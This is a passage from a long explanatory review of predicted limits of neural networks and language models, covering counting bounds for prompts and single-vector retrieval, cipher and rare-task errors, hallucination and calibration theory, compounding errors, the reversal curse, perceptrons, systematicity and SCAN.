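Beyond this length, the maximum share of texts the model could reach shrinks by a factor of V with each extra token. Success should therefore end abruptly at a length proportional to the number of prompt vectors.

Pythia-160M, a small open model, has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Meyer and colleagues measured r as 63.62 and took ε to be 2⁻¹⁰, the step between neighbouring 16-bit numbers just above 1. The formula gives a limit of 768 × ln(130,295) ÷ ln(50,304), or about 835 tokens for each prompt vector. The measured value was about 90 tokens, 9.24 times smaller. Doubling r would add only about 49 tokens to the limit, because r appears inside a logarithm.

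Across seven models, the simple formula's limit on tokens per vector was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured value. Meyer and colleagues then adjusted the formula because a network's internal vectors fill only part of the available space, and some tokens take up a much larger share of it than others. This reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8, so their summary of the bound as tight to within a factor of 10 is slightly generous. The simple formula also gets some differences between models wrong. Its limit for Qwen-2.5-1.5B is about 1,630 tokens per vector, nearly twice the limit for Pythia-160M, but the measured value for Qwen was lower than for Pythia, at about 80.

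The other two predictions fit the results better. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, success fell sharply beyond a certain length, and as the number of vectors rose from one to five, this length grew almost exactly in proportion. However, anyone who thought that each vector holds a fixed amount of information would have predicted the same.

These factors come from book passages, and the bound isn't strictly a limit for those, because it restricts how many texts a model can produce, not which ones, and natural passages are a tiny minority of all possible token strings. Random strings would be a fairer test. With the same number of vectors, models could reproduce only random strings that were shorter than the book passages, so the gap between the formula and the results would be wider.

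Meyer and colleagues also say their theory explains why transformers fail to copy long strings, but this argument is much weaker. A model copying a text has all of it in the prompt, and the formula allows hundreds of output tokens for every prompt vector, so it doesn't rule out copying. A second theorem gives a limit for prompts of any length, under a further assumption about the model's precision. If that precision is the same 2⁻¹⁰, the limit for Pythia-160M is a number with about 4,000 digits. In the experiment, models trained to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens began to fail abruptly on somewhat longer strings. A limit of that size can't explain those failures, which look more like ordinary problems with length generalization.

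The counting argument applies to any network with bounded values and finite precision, possibly including state-space models. It therefore gives little reason to expect a replacement for the transformer to do better.

### Search with one vector per document

Many search systems use a neural network to turn each document into a single vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The network turns the user's query into another vector, and the system returns the documents whose vectors score highest against it. To compute a score, the system multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the products. This is fast because the system can compute the document vectors in advance. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions, which is the length of each list, limits which combinations of documents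 such a system can return.

Suppose that a system has to be able to return any set of k documents out of n. Every document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, and all the vectors have length 1. Each set then needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores keeps any two of these query vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions the larger ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of the smaller ones, so

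d ≥ ln C(n, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the system needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any pair, 52 for any set of 10, 425 for any set of 100 and 3,296 for any set of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. The theorem therefore rules out tasks that real systems might face, but only those with long lists of results. Weller and colleagues argue that users increasingly ask for unusual combinations, such as novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand.

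For short lists, Weller and colleagues relied on an experiment. They left out the language model and let an optimiser adjust the query and document vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. They reason that if this procedure fails, no real embedding model can succeed. With 100 documents, the procedure needed more than 18 dimensions, whereas the theorem requires only 4. They fitted a curve to these results and extrapolated it to 4,096 dimensions, where it gives a maximum of about 250 million documents.

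But the optimiser may have missed solutions that exist. The experiment required only the correct ranking, with no minimum gap in scores, and four dimensions are enough for that. Each document gets its own angle t and the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t), scaled to length 1. For any two documents with angles a and b, there is a query that ranks all documents by −(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)), which is highest for exactly those two. The gaps become tiny in a large collection, which makes this method impractical for a search engine, but with 100 documents a computer can still tell the scores apart. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) analyses the same problem and concludes that the number of dimensions needed by the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

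Weller and colleagues also built a test in plain English, called LIMIT. The documents describe what people like, for example "Jon likes Apples", and the queries are questions such as "who likes Apples?" Each query has two correct documents, and the queries cover every pair from a small group of documents. Even the best embedding models did badly on it.

This failure is consistent with the theorem, but as with parity, the theorem doesn't explain it. For pairs, the bound is only 10 dimensions with 100,000 documents, and leading embedding models have hundreds or thousands. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that independent studies found that geometry is not the main source of LIMIT's difficulty. They attribute it to general failures of learning, or to relevant documents getting lost among many irrelevant ones. On realistic search tests, too, embedding models often do far worse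 than the geometry of their document vectors would allow.

Comparisons with systems that use several vectors provide evidence that a single vector is itself the obstacle. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) describes a test on artificial data where each query has several correct answers in different places. Systems with one query vector found all the answers in at most 20% of cases, while a system with several query vectors always found them all. The single-vector system scored zero on one version of the data because it had learned to predict the average of the correct answers, which in that data was always zero. However, the data was built to produce this failure.

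Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for certain collections a system with one vector per text needs exponentially large vectors, while a system with several vectors per text needs only a moderate total size. They also tested real models on a benchmark called ANDOR, where fine-tuning barely helped the single-vector models but substantially improved the multi-vector ones. This is better evidence than LIMIT's low scores because it shows that some additional training was not enough to remove the failure.

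Weller and colleagues name two other ways around their bound, a more expressive scoring method and cross-encoders. A cross-encoder reads the query and a document together and gives the pair a score, so it never has to compress either into one vector. It is usually a transformer, like the embedding models it would replace, so the bound restricts a particular way of using the network. Cross-encoders are slower, because they have to read every candidate document again for each new query.

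## Can failures be predicted from how a model is trained and generates text?

R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist now at Yale University, and his colleagues began with the text a model learned from. None of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues tested considers that text. McCoy and his colleagues first published their predictions in September 2023, in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.

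### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of that paper, explains its method with an example from biology. The body plan of mammals evolved for walking on four legs, which is partly why people, who walk on two, get back pain. Similarly, a system trained to predict Internet text may have trouble with other kinds of tasks. To work out which ones, a forecaster looks at what the system was trained to do, its training data and its architecture, and asks what sort of solution would result.

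Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

where P(output) is the probability of the sentence as a piece of text in its own right. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so the first factor should be zero for all others and P(output) shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose a model puts the first factor at 0.9 for the correct sentence and 0.1 for a wrong sentence that is twenty times as likely in ordinary text. The wrong sentence then wins by 2 to 0.9.

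McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They should also do better at tasks common in the training data, because more training examples give them better estimates. They should sometimes do better when the input is likely, mainly on tasks that depend on that particular input having appeared in the training data.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 and four other models 11 tasks:

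- decoding or encoding shift ciphers, a keyboard cipher and Pig Latin
- reversing a list of words, sorting it, counting it and forming acronyms from it
- swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before
- multiplying three-digit numbers and applying a linear function
- giving the birthdays of public figures

The table shows some of GPT-4's results. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is the most common one online because people use it to hide spoilers.

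| Factor | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Probability of the answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Frequency of the task | Decoding with different shifts | at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 | under 3% for all other shifts |
| Frequency of the task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% with the usual rules | 23% with a rare variant |
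| Probability of the input | Encoding in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4's errors are stronger evidence than its scores. In a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". For a message encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. We would expect fluent, familiar sentences like these from a model that falls back on P(output) when it can't decode the message, but garbled text from one that was merely bad at ciphers.

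The prediction about inputs is harder to assess, because it is only that their probability will sometimes matter. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks but a large effect on birthdays, as expected, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they predict some tasks will be harder than others for LLMs, not impossible, so they aren't forecasting a limit. They also don't attribute these difficulties to the transformer, because they expect any system that models the distribution of text to favor likely answers, and any system that learns from statistics to do better at common tasks.

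### Tests on newer models

OpenAI released o1 a year after McCoy and colleagues first published their predictions, so it was a fairer test of them than GPT-4. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that an early version of o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely ones. o1 was much better than GPT-4 overall, but its gap between likely and unlikely messages was at least as large.

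The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared on the original tests, where o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of each task. But it scored close to 100% on some tasks, which would hide any difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although it got almost all of both right.

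Later evidence on ciphers is more limited. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions, which helped most with uncommon shifts. Some of the benefit may come from explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. In one analysis of rot-13 errors in *CipherBank* (2025), 38% were wrongly decoded names and only about 1% were failures of reasoning. This fits the prediction, because names are hard to guess from context, but to be sure we would need to know how often models got other words wrong.

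Programming gives a more demanding test of rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11% in any of five obscure languages, even with several rounds of feedback. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them. Another, Whitespace, is written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks.

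Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap largely to rarity, since GitHub has about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects, but they acknowledge that these languages are also designed to be hard. McCoy's comparison of ciphers that shift letters by 12 and by 13 isolates the effect of rarity better, because the two ciphers are equally complex.

Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run their code, edit files and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. In Brainfuck, it typically wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues made it write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29 of the 80 problems, down from 79. By writing Python, the model had replaced a rare task with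 a common one, which is consistent with the prediction.

The results also show that rarity wasn't the main reason agents did better in some obscure languages than in others. Brainfuck is more common than Whitespace, with 2,028 tagged projects on GitHub compared with 125, but the six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 35% in Brainfuck and 84% in Whitespace.

### Why calibrated models make up facts

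In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala predicted a failure rate rather than just a direction. Their theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 8 of them were the only ones of their species, the chance that the next bird is from a new species is about 8%.

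Similarly, if many birthdays in the training data appear only once, there must be many more that never appear. A model that imitates the training text will mention such birthdays about as often as people do, but it can only guess the dates. In the 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues, the error rate of a base model is, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

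Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, w is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration.

If s is 20%, the formula gives a minimum below the 20% usually quoted. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

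A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weaker form of calibration. It splits possible answers into those the model gives more than a certain probability and the rest. A model counts as calibrated if the more probable group makes up the same share of its output as of the training text. Pre-training pushes δ, the difference between these two shares, towards zero, because if scaling one group's probabilities up or down would lower the training penalty, training should already have made that change.

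The predicted minimum hallucination rate can't be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises the facts it has seen, mixes in random unseen statements at a suitable rate, and remains calibrated while hallucinating at close to that minimum. But according to *Innovation* (2026), one version of the original bound becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough, unless one assumes that the unseen facts are similar in probability.

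*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested whether the bound could be used as an equation to predict actual hallucination rates. The coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data, so the study used the theory only to predict the direction of effects. A developer can expect more hallucination about facts that appear once, but can't calculate the next model's hallucination rate from the share of such facts.

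### Abstaining instead of guessing

A model can avoid the minimum error rate by answering "I don't know". If it does this for every birthday it hasn't seen, it makes no errors, and the formula implies that δ is large. δ is large because people who write about someone's birthday usually know it, so the training text rarely contains "I don't know" where the date would go. A model that abstains no longer imitates the text, although it may still judge its own confidence accurately.

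*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* nevertheless treats some rate of hallucination as guaranteed. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can't help with most requests. They also cite proofs that, for many types of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or miss much of the valid text. The theory therefore supports forecasting a trade-off between errors and coverage better than it supports forecasting that errors will never go away.

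Post-training could teach models to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being correct scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, while abstaining scores 0.

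Guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary grading, but that doesn't prove grading is why hallucinations persist, because the effect of grading depends on how developers respond to the tests. The explanation would gain support if laboratories changed only the grading and the models then guessed less.

Artificial Analysis reported a 4% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon, which shows how much abstaining can reduce wrong answers. At that rate, a model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly gives only one or two wrong answers, because the rate applies to the other 40 questions.

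Other tests give much worse results. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64% of answers that contained a hedge were wrong, but so were 40% of those without one. These and the other published percentages imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong. Three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader could hardly have spotted them from the wording. When a question left out information needed to answer it, models stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 6% of their answers. The two sets of figures come from different questions and measure different things, so they aren't evidence of a trend. They show that no single number describes how much current models hallucinate, which makes it harder to grade Gary Marcus's forecast that hallucination would persist.

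### Errors that compound

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the way LLMs generate text dooms them. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, or about 37%. For a 1,000-token answer, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

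The calculation is correct if every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. Real errors may cluster. If 2% of a model's 100-token answers contain 50 wrong tokens each and the rest contain none, 1% of its tokens are wrong but 98% of its answers are correct.

Correcting errors makes a similar difference. If a model corrects a share r of its errors, the probability of a lasting error per token falls from e to e(1 − r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the success rate for 100 tokens rises from 37% to 90%.

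Whether a model recovers from a wrong step depends on how often it writes down the current state of the problem. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) compared models that did this at different intervals. When the researchers inserted a state from another problem, models that wrote down every state tended to ignore their earlier work and continue from the inserted one. For these models, a wrong intermediate result leads to a wrong answer, as LeCun assumed. Models that rarely wrote down the state often reached the right answer despite writing wrong steps, because their answers depended little on those steps.

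*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often a stronger model can continue from a weaker model's wrong reasoning and still reach the right answer. It distinguishes these recoveries from cases where the stronger model stays anchored to the mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the text, and that increasing model size alone didn't fix this. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect.

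Tools help models recover from mistakes by revealing them. On one problem described by Sharma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program of 1,884 characters that failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate a new version, which was 13 times as long and passed every test. LeCun's formula doesn't apply to those 24,500 characters, since ordinary software produced them. Feedback is useful only to a model that can act on it. Being allowed to run code more often helped Opus but made little difference to the weaker Haiku 4.5.

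Longer tasks are still harder. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems that are easy but tedious for people. The models could not solve any of these problems once they were large enough. Compounding errors would produce this result, but so would losing track of long inputs.

METR, an AI testing organization, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

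These results contradict LeCun's conclusion more than his formula. Toby Ord, a philosopher, showed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's earlier results well. On that model, success still declines exponentially with task length, but the risk per minute fell by a factor of about 90, from about 18% for GPT-4 to about 0.2% for Opus 4.5. If a five-hour task takes an agent 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate means that about 0.0007% of tokens introduce a lasting error. LeCun gave no reason why e should stay near 1%, so his argument could not establish how long a task must be for future models to fail at it.

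Compounding errors are still a serious problem for anyone who needs high reliability. If the risk of failure is constant per minute, a model that completes 320-minute tasks half the time would complete 80% of tasks that take about 103 minutes, but it would reach 99% only on tasks under five minutes.

### Facts learned in one direction

The training objective also suggests that a model may learn a fact in only one direction. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of the mother's name after the son's, but doesn't directly raise the probability of the son's name after the mother's. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Kalai and colleagues list this asymmetry among the proposed causes of hallucination.

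Part of the gap might arise because websites mention celebrities far more often than their parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts that appeared in only one order, and the models failed when asked about them in the other order. A model could still reverse a fact that appeared in its prompt, so it was capable of the inference.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact. These models answered many reverse questions that normally trained models could not. Developers can also add text that states a fact the other way round. Neither method requires a new architecture.

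### Directions, rates and changes of training

| Prediction | Direction or magnitude | Result | What reduced the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely answers and common tasks are easier | Direction | Correct for GPT-4; in o1, the effect of task frequency was much weaker | Training to reason in steps, and tools |
| Base models make errors about facts seen once | Minimum rate | Useful for direction, but not for calculating actual rates | Post-training that teaches models to abstain |
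| Errors compound with length | Magnitude, if e is known | Success still falls with length, but much more slowly | Lower error rates, checking and tools |
| Models learn facts in one direction | Direction | Correct for GPT-4 and for models trained on invented facts | Training on reversed text |

The reversal curse is the clearest case of a failure that changing only the training can largely remove. Post-training can also reduce hallucination without changing the architecture, though the model then leaves more questions unanswered. The improvement in o1 is harder to classify, because OpenAI changed the training and also let the model write much more before answering. METR's results reflect both better models and better harnesses, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from training.

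Predictions about which inputs would be harder lasted longest, partly because they are less specific. McCoy and his colleagues predicted that likely cipher messages would be easier than unlikely ones, and this remained true even as accuracy on the least likely messages rose from 13% for GPT-4 to 47% for o1. A forecast that accuracy on the least likely messages would stay below 20% would have failed about a year after they first published their work.

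## What became of the limits predicted for early neural networks?

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest neural networks cannot do certain tasks, however long they are trained. Those proofs still hold, but they also guessed that networks with more layers would not be worth pursuing, which turned out to be badly wrong. Later critics made claims about the limits of the networks of their own day, and experiments since then have helped show whether those limits came from the networks' design or their training.

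### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

A perceptron makes a yes-or-no decision by adding up weighted evidence. The simplest version is a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ.

No such unit can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ cannot be negative. Either input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

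Minsky and Papert mostly studied stronger machines, in which fixed detectors first examine the inputs and the unit then weighs the detectors' outputs. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of inputs that any one detector examines. Exclusive-or is parity for two bits, and *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, states the general theorem that parity on n bits requires order n. A perceptron therefore can't compute parity unless at least one detector examines every input.

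The proof begins by supposing that a perceptron of order k computes the parity of n inputs. Shuffling the inputs never changes their parity, so the weighted sum still gives the right answer when averaged over all shuffles. The averaged sum depends only on m, the number of 1s. For example, a detector that checks whether two particular inputs are both 1 contributes an amount proportional to m(m − 1). In general, the sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be above the threshold when m is odd and not above it when m is even, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

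Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for networks with several layers of trainable units. Their intuitive judgment was that the extension to such networks was sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject that judgment.

One extra layer is enough for exclusive-or. One hidden unit, placed between the inputs and the output, can detect whether at least one input is 1, and another can detect whether both are. The output unit then subtracts the second signal from the first. In 1969 researchers lacked a practical way to train hidden units. From 1986 many of them used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how to change each weight. *Connectionism and the mind* (Bechtel, 2002) covers early networks that learned exclusive-or and the pronunciation of words by this method. Developers still use backpropagation to train transformers, which have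 dozens of layers.

The theorems were about one class of network, and within that class they hold for any training method. The judgment about multilayer networks covered a much larger class and failed. Many readers missed the difference. Papert (1988) recalled that people had taken the book as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind. He said it had really shown serious limitations of one-layer perceptrons, and had been misleading in what it suggested beyond that. (A later section covers what happened to research funding after 1969.)

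### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

By the late 1980s many psychologists were using multilayer networks as models of the mind, an approach known as connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, objected that these models could not explain systematicity, the basic fact about thought that people who can understand one sentence can also understand others built from the same parts in the same way. In an example from Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".

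A symbolic system might represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and a, b and c for the three people. The same symbols and the rule for combining them let it represent I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". It can also replace a with "someone" and infer that someone introduced Bill to Claire. In a network, the pattern of activity for a sentence need not contain any part that stands for Ann. The network could therefore handle one sentence and not the other, and connectionist theory did not explain why human minds never do this.

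Connectionists had several replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. Paul Smolensky agreed that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically, while networks need considerable ingenuity to achieve it. He proposed representing a sentence by multiplying a vector for each role, such as the person making the introduction, by a vector for whoever fills it. Other critics doubted that human thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed.

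It was hard to test Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by building a network, because a failed network supported their view and a successful one didn't count against it. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the dilemma connectionists faced. If their networks had no structured representations, the networks merely associated one thing with another and could not account for much of thought. If the networks did have them, they merely implemented a symbolic system and added nothing to psychology.

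Behavior alone can't settle the question either. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored all four as a list would behave systematically, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four rather than only some of them.

Researchers have often treated Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a forecast about behavior. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes it as a conjecture that neural networks cannot generalize strongly, and calls the evidence inconclusive. A 1998 study found that networks did not always generalize to new pairs of items, while studies from 2007 and 2009 found that recurrent networks could behave systematically in a language task. But *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn set no limit on what a network could implement. They made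 a claim about what all connectionist theories could explain, and named no task that a network would fail. Philosophers can still defend that claim, but benchmark scores cannot confirm or refute it.

### Why a network failed on odd numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, made a claim much easier to test. He showed that a common type of network could not learn to apply a simple rule to every case. In the experiment he later described to Hoffmann, a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units had to copy a ten-digit binary number. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them perfectly. When he trained it on even numbers alone, it turned odd numbers into even ones by ending them in 0. People he informally asked about a five-digit version copied the final 1.

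The cause is visible in the equations for backpropagation. After each example, the weight from a hidden unit to an output unit changes by

learning rate × error signal × activation of the hidden unit

where the error signal is

(target − output) × output × (1 − output)

With only even numbers in training, the target for the last output unit was always 0. Outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so target minus output was always negative, and therefore the error signal was too. In a standard network of this type, the hidden units' activations are positive, so every update lowered every weight into the last output unit. The unit learned to stay near 0 whatever the input, which was correct for all the training numbers.

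The other nine output units learned to copy their digits, but their targets and outputs are not in the equation for the weights into the tenth, so what they learned could not help train the tenth. The input layer had a similar problem. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from, and the last input unit was always 0 during training. Its weights therefore kept their random starting values, and a 1 in the last place sent meaningless signals into the hidden layer.

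Training on additional even numbers would not have helped, and Marcus found that more hidden units, more layers and different learning rates didn't help either. Practice with the last digit on another task also didn't help. He taught a network to copy both even and odd numbers, then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. Reversal puts the last digit first, so the first output unit always had a target of 0 during this training, and the network failed to reverse odd numbers.

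Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer was a reasonable induction, since "copy nine digits and write 0" fits the even numbers as well as "copy all ten" does. But he noted that people choose to copy all ten. He expected the same failure whenever a rule covers every item in a class and gives each item its own answer, as when English speakers add "-ed" to a new verb.

Training on odd numbers as well would have solved the problem, because the last output unit would then have had targets of 1. A different design could have solved it with even numbers alone. For example, a network could use the same unit to copy every digit, one position at a time, so that whatever it learned from the first nine digits would also apply to the tenth. Marcus accepted that this would work but counted it as an implementation of a symbolic program that copies each digit until none are left. He also cited networks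 with built-in variables, one of which had solved the copying task.

Marcus's prediction held for the networks it covered, those whose design and training together made each weight learn independently of the others. He did not extend it to all neural networks, and in *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001) he complained that audiences kept mistaking him for an opponent of the whole approach.

Part of the argument doesn't apply to transformers, because they use the same weights at every position. They have no output unit just for the last digit, so a transformer that has learned to write a 1 elsewhere could write one there too. It might still learn from even numbers that the last digit is always 0, since it also receives information about position. The argument applies more directly to vocabulary. A transformer has a separate output for each token, and ordinary training lowers the output for a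 token that never appears as a target. Language models largely avoid this problem by spelling new words with familiar tokens.

In the interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said that neural networks in general "are not getting the abstract meaning of anything". The 1998 analysis does not establish this broader claim. Marcus supported it with failures in newer systems.

### Learning to "jump"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's thought experiment into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and a network has to translate each one into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks.

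| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks could generalize, since one of them answered about 93% of new commands correctly after training on only 4% of the total. They did well with "turn left" because other commands, such as "walk left", also include the action of turning left. However, the action JUMP occurred in training only as the complete answer to "jump". As with the last digit in Marcus's experiment, the network had no examples in which this output was correct in other circumstances.

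Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training data gradually raised accuracy on the remaining combinations, to 38% after 8 examples, 78% after 16 and 88% after 32. A learner that had learned the rule should have improved all at once. Even the network that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes. For example, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

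Lake and Baroni concluded that the recurrent networks of the time could not extract systematic rules from their training data, and they suggested several remedies. Networks with other designs soon did better, so the scores from 2017 were not a limit on all neural networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole input, did better on SCAN, although their errors followed no clear pattern. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a new recurrent design that did substantially better than earlier ones.

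### Practice at combining words

As one remedy, Lake and Baroni had suggested training a network on many related tasks so that it would learn how to learn. They tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a small transformer and 100,000 training episodes, each built around a miniature language. In one language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat the preceding circle three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. For each language, the network received 14 examples and had to interpret new phrases. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out the meanings from the examples in its input.

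A method called meta-learning for compositionality removed the failure on "jump". For SCAN, the method kept changing the meanings of words during training, so that the network constantly practised using newly learned words. A transformer trained this way got 99.8% of the "jump" combinations right. The same transformer with ordinary training got 0.7%, slightly worse than the best recurrent network of 2017. The failure was therefore a limit of the training method, since changing the training fixed it and switching to a standard transformer did not.

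The network with meta-learning, however, got none of the longer commands right. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. But it got 78% of the longer phrases right in the miniature languages. Lake and Baroni took this result as a sign that more suitable practice might solve the problem, so these failures don't establish a limit of the transformer either.

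Lake and Baroni also compared the network with 25 people on one of the miniature languages. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%, and both made similar types of mistakes. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training data, at about the rate people made them. Unlike the network, the people had also needed no practice on thousands of other languages.

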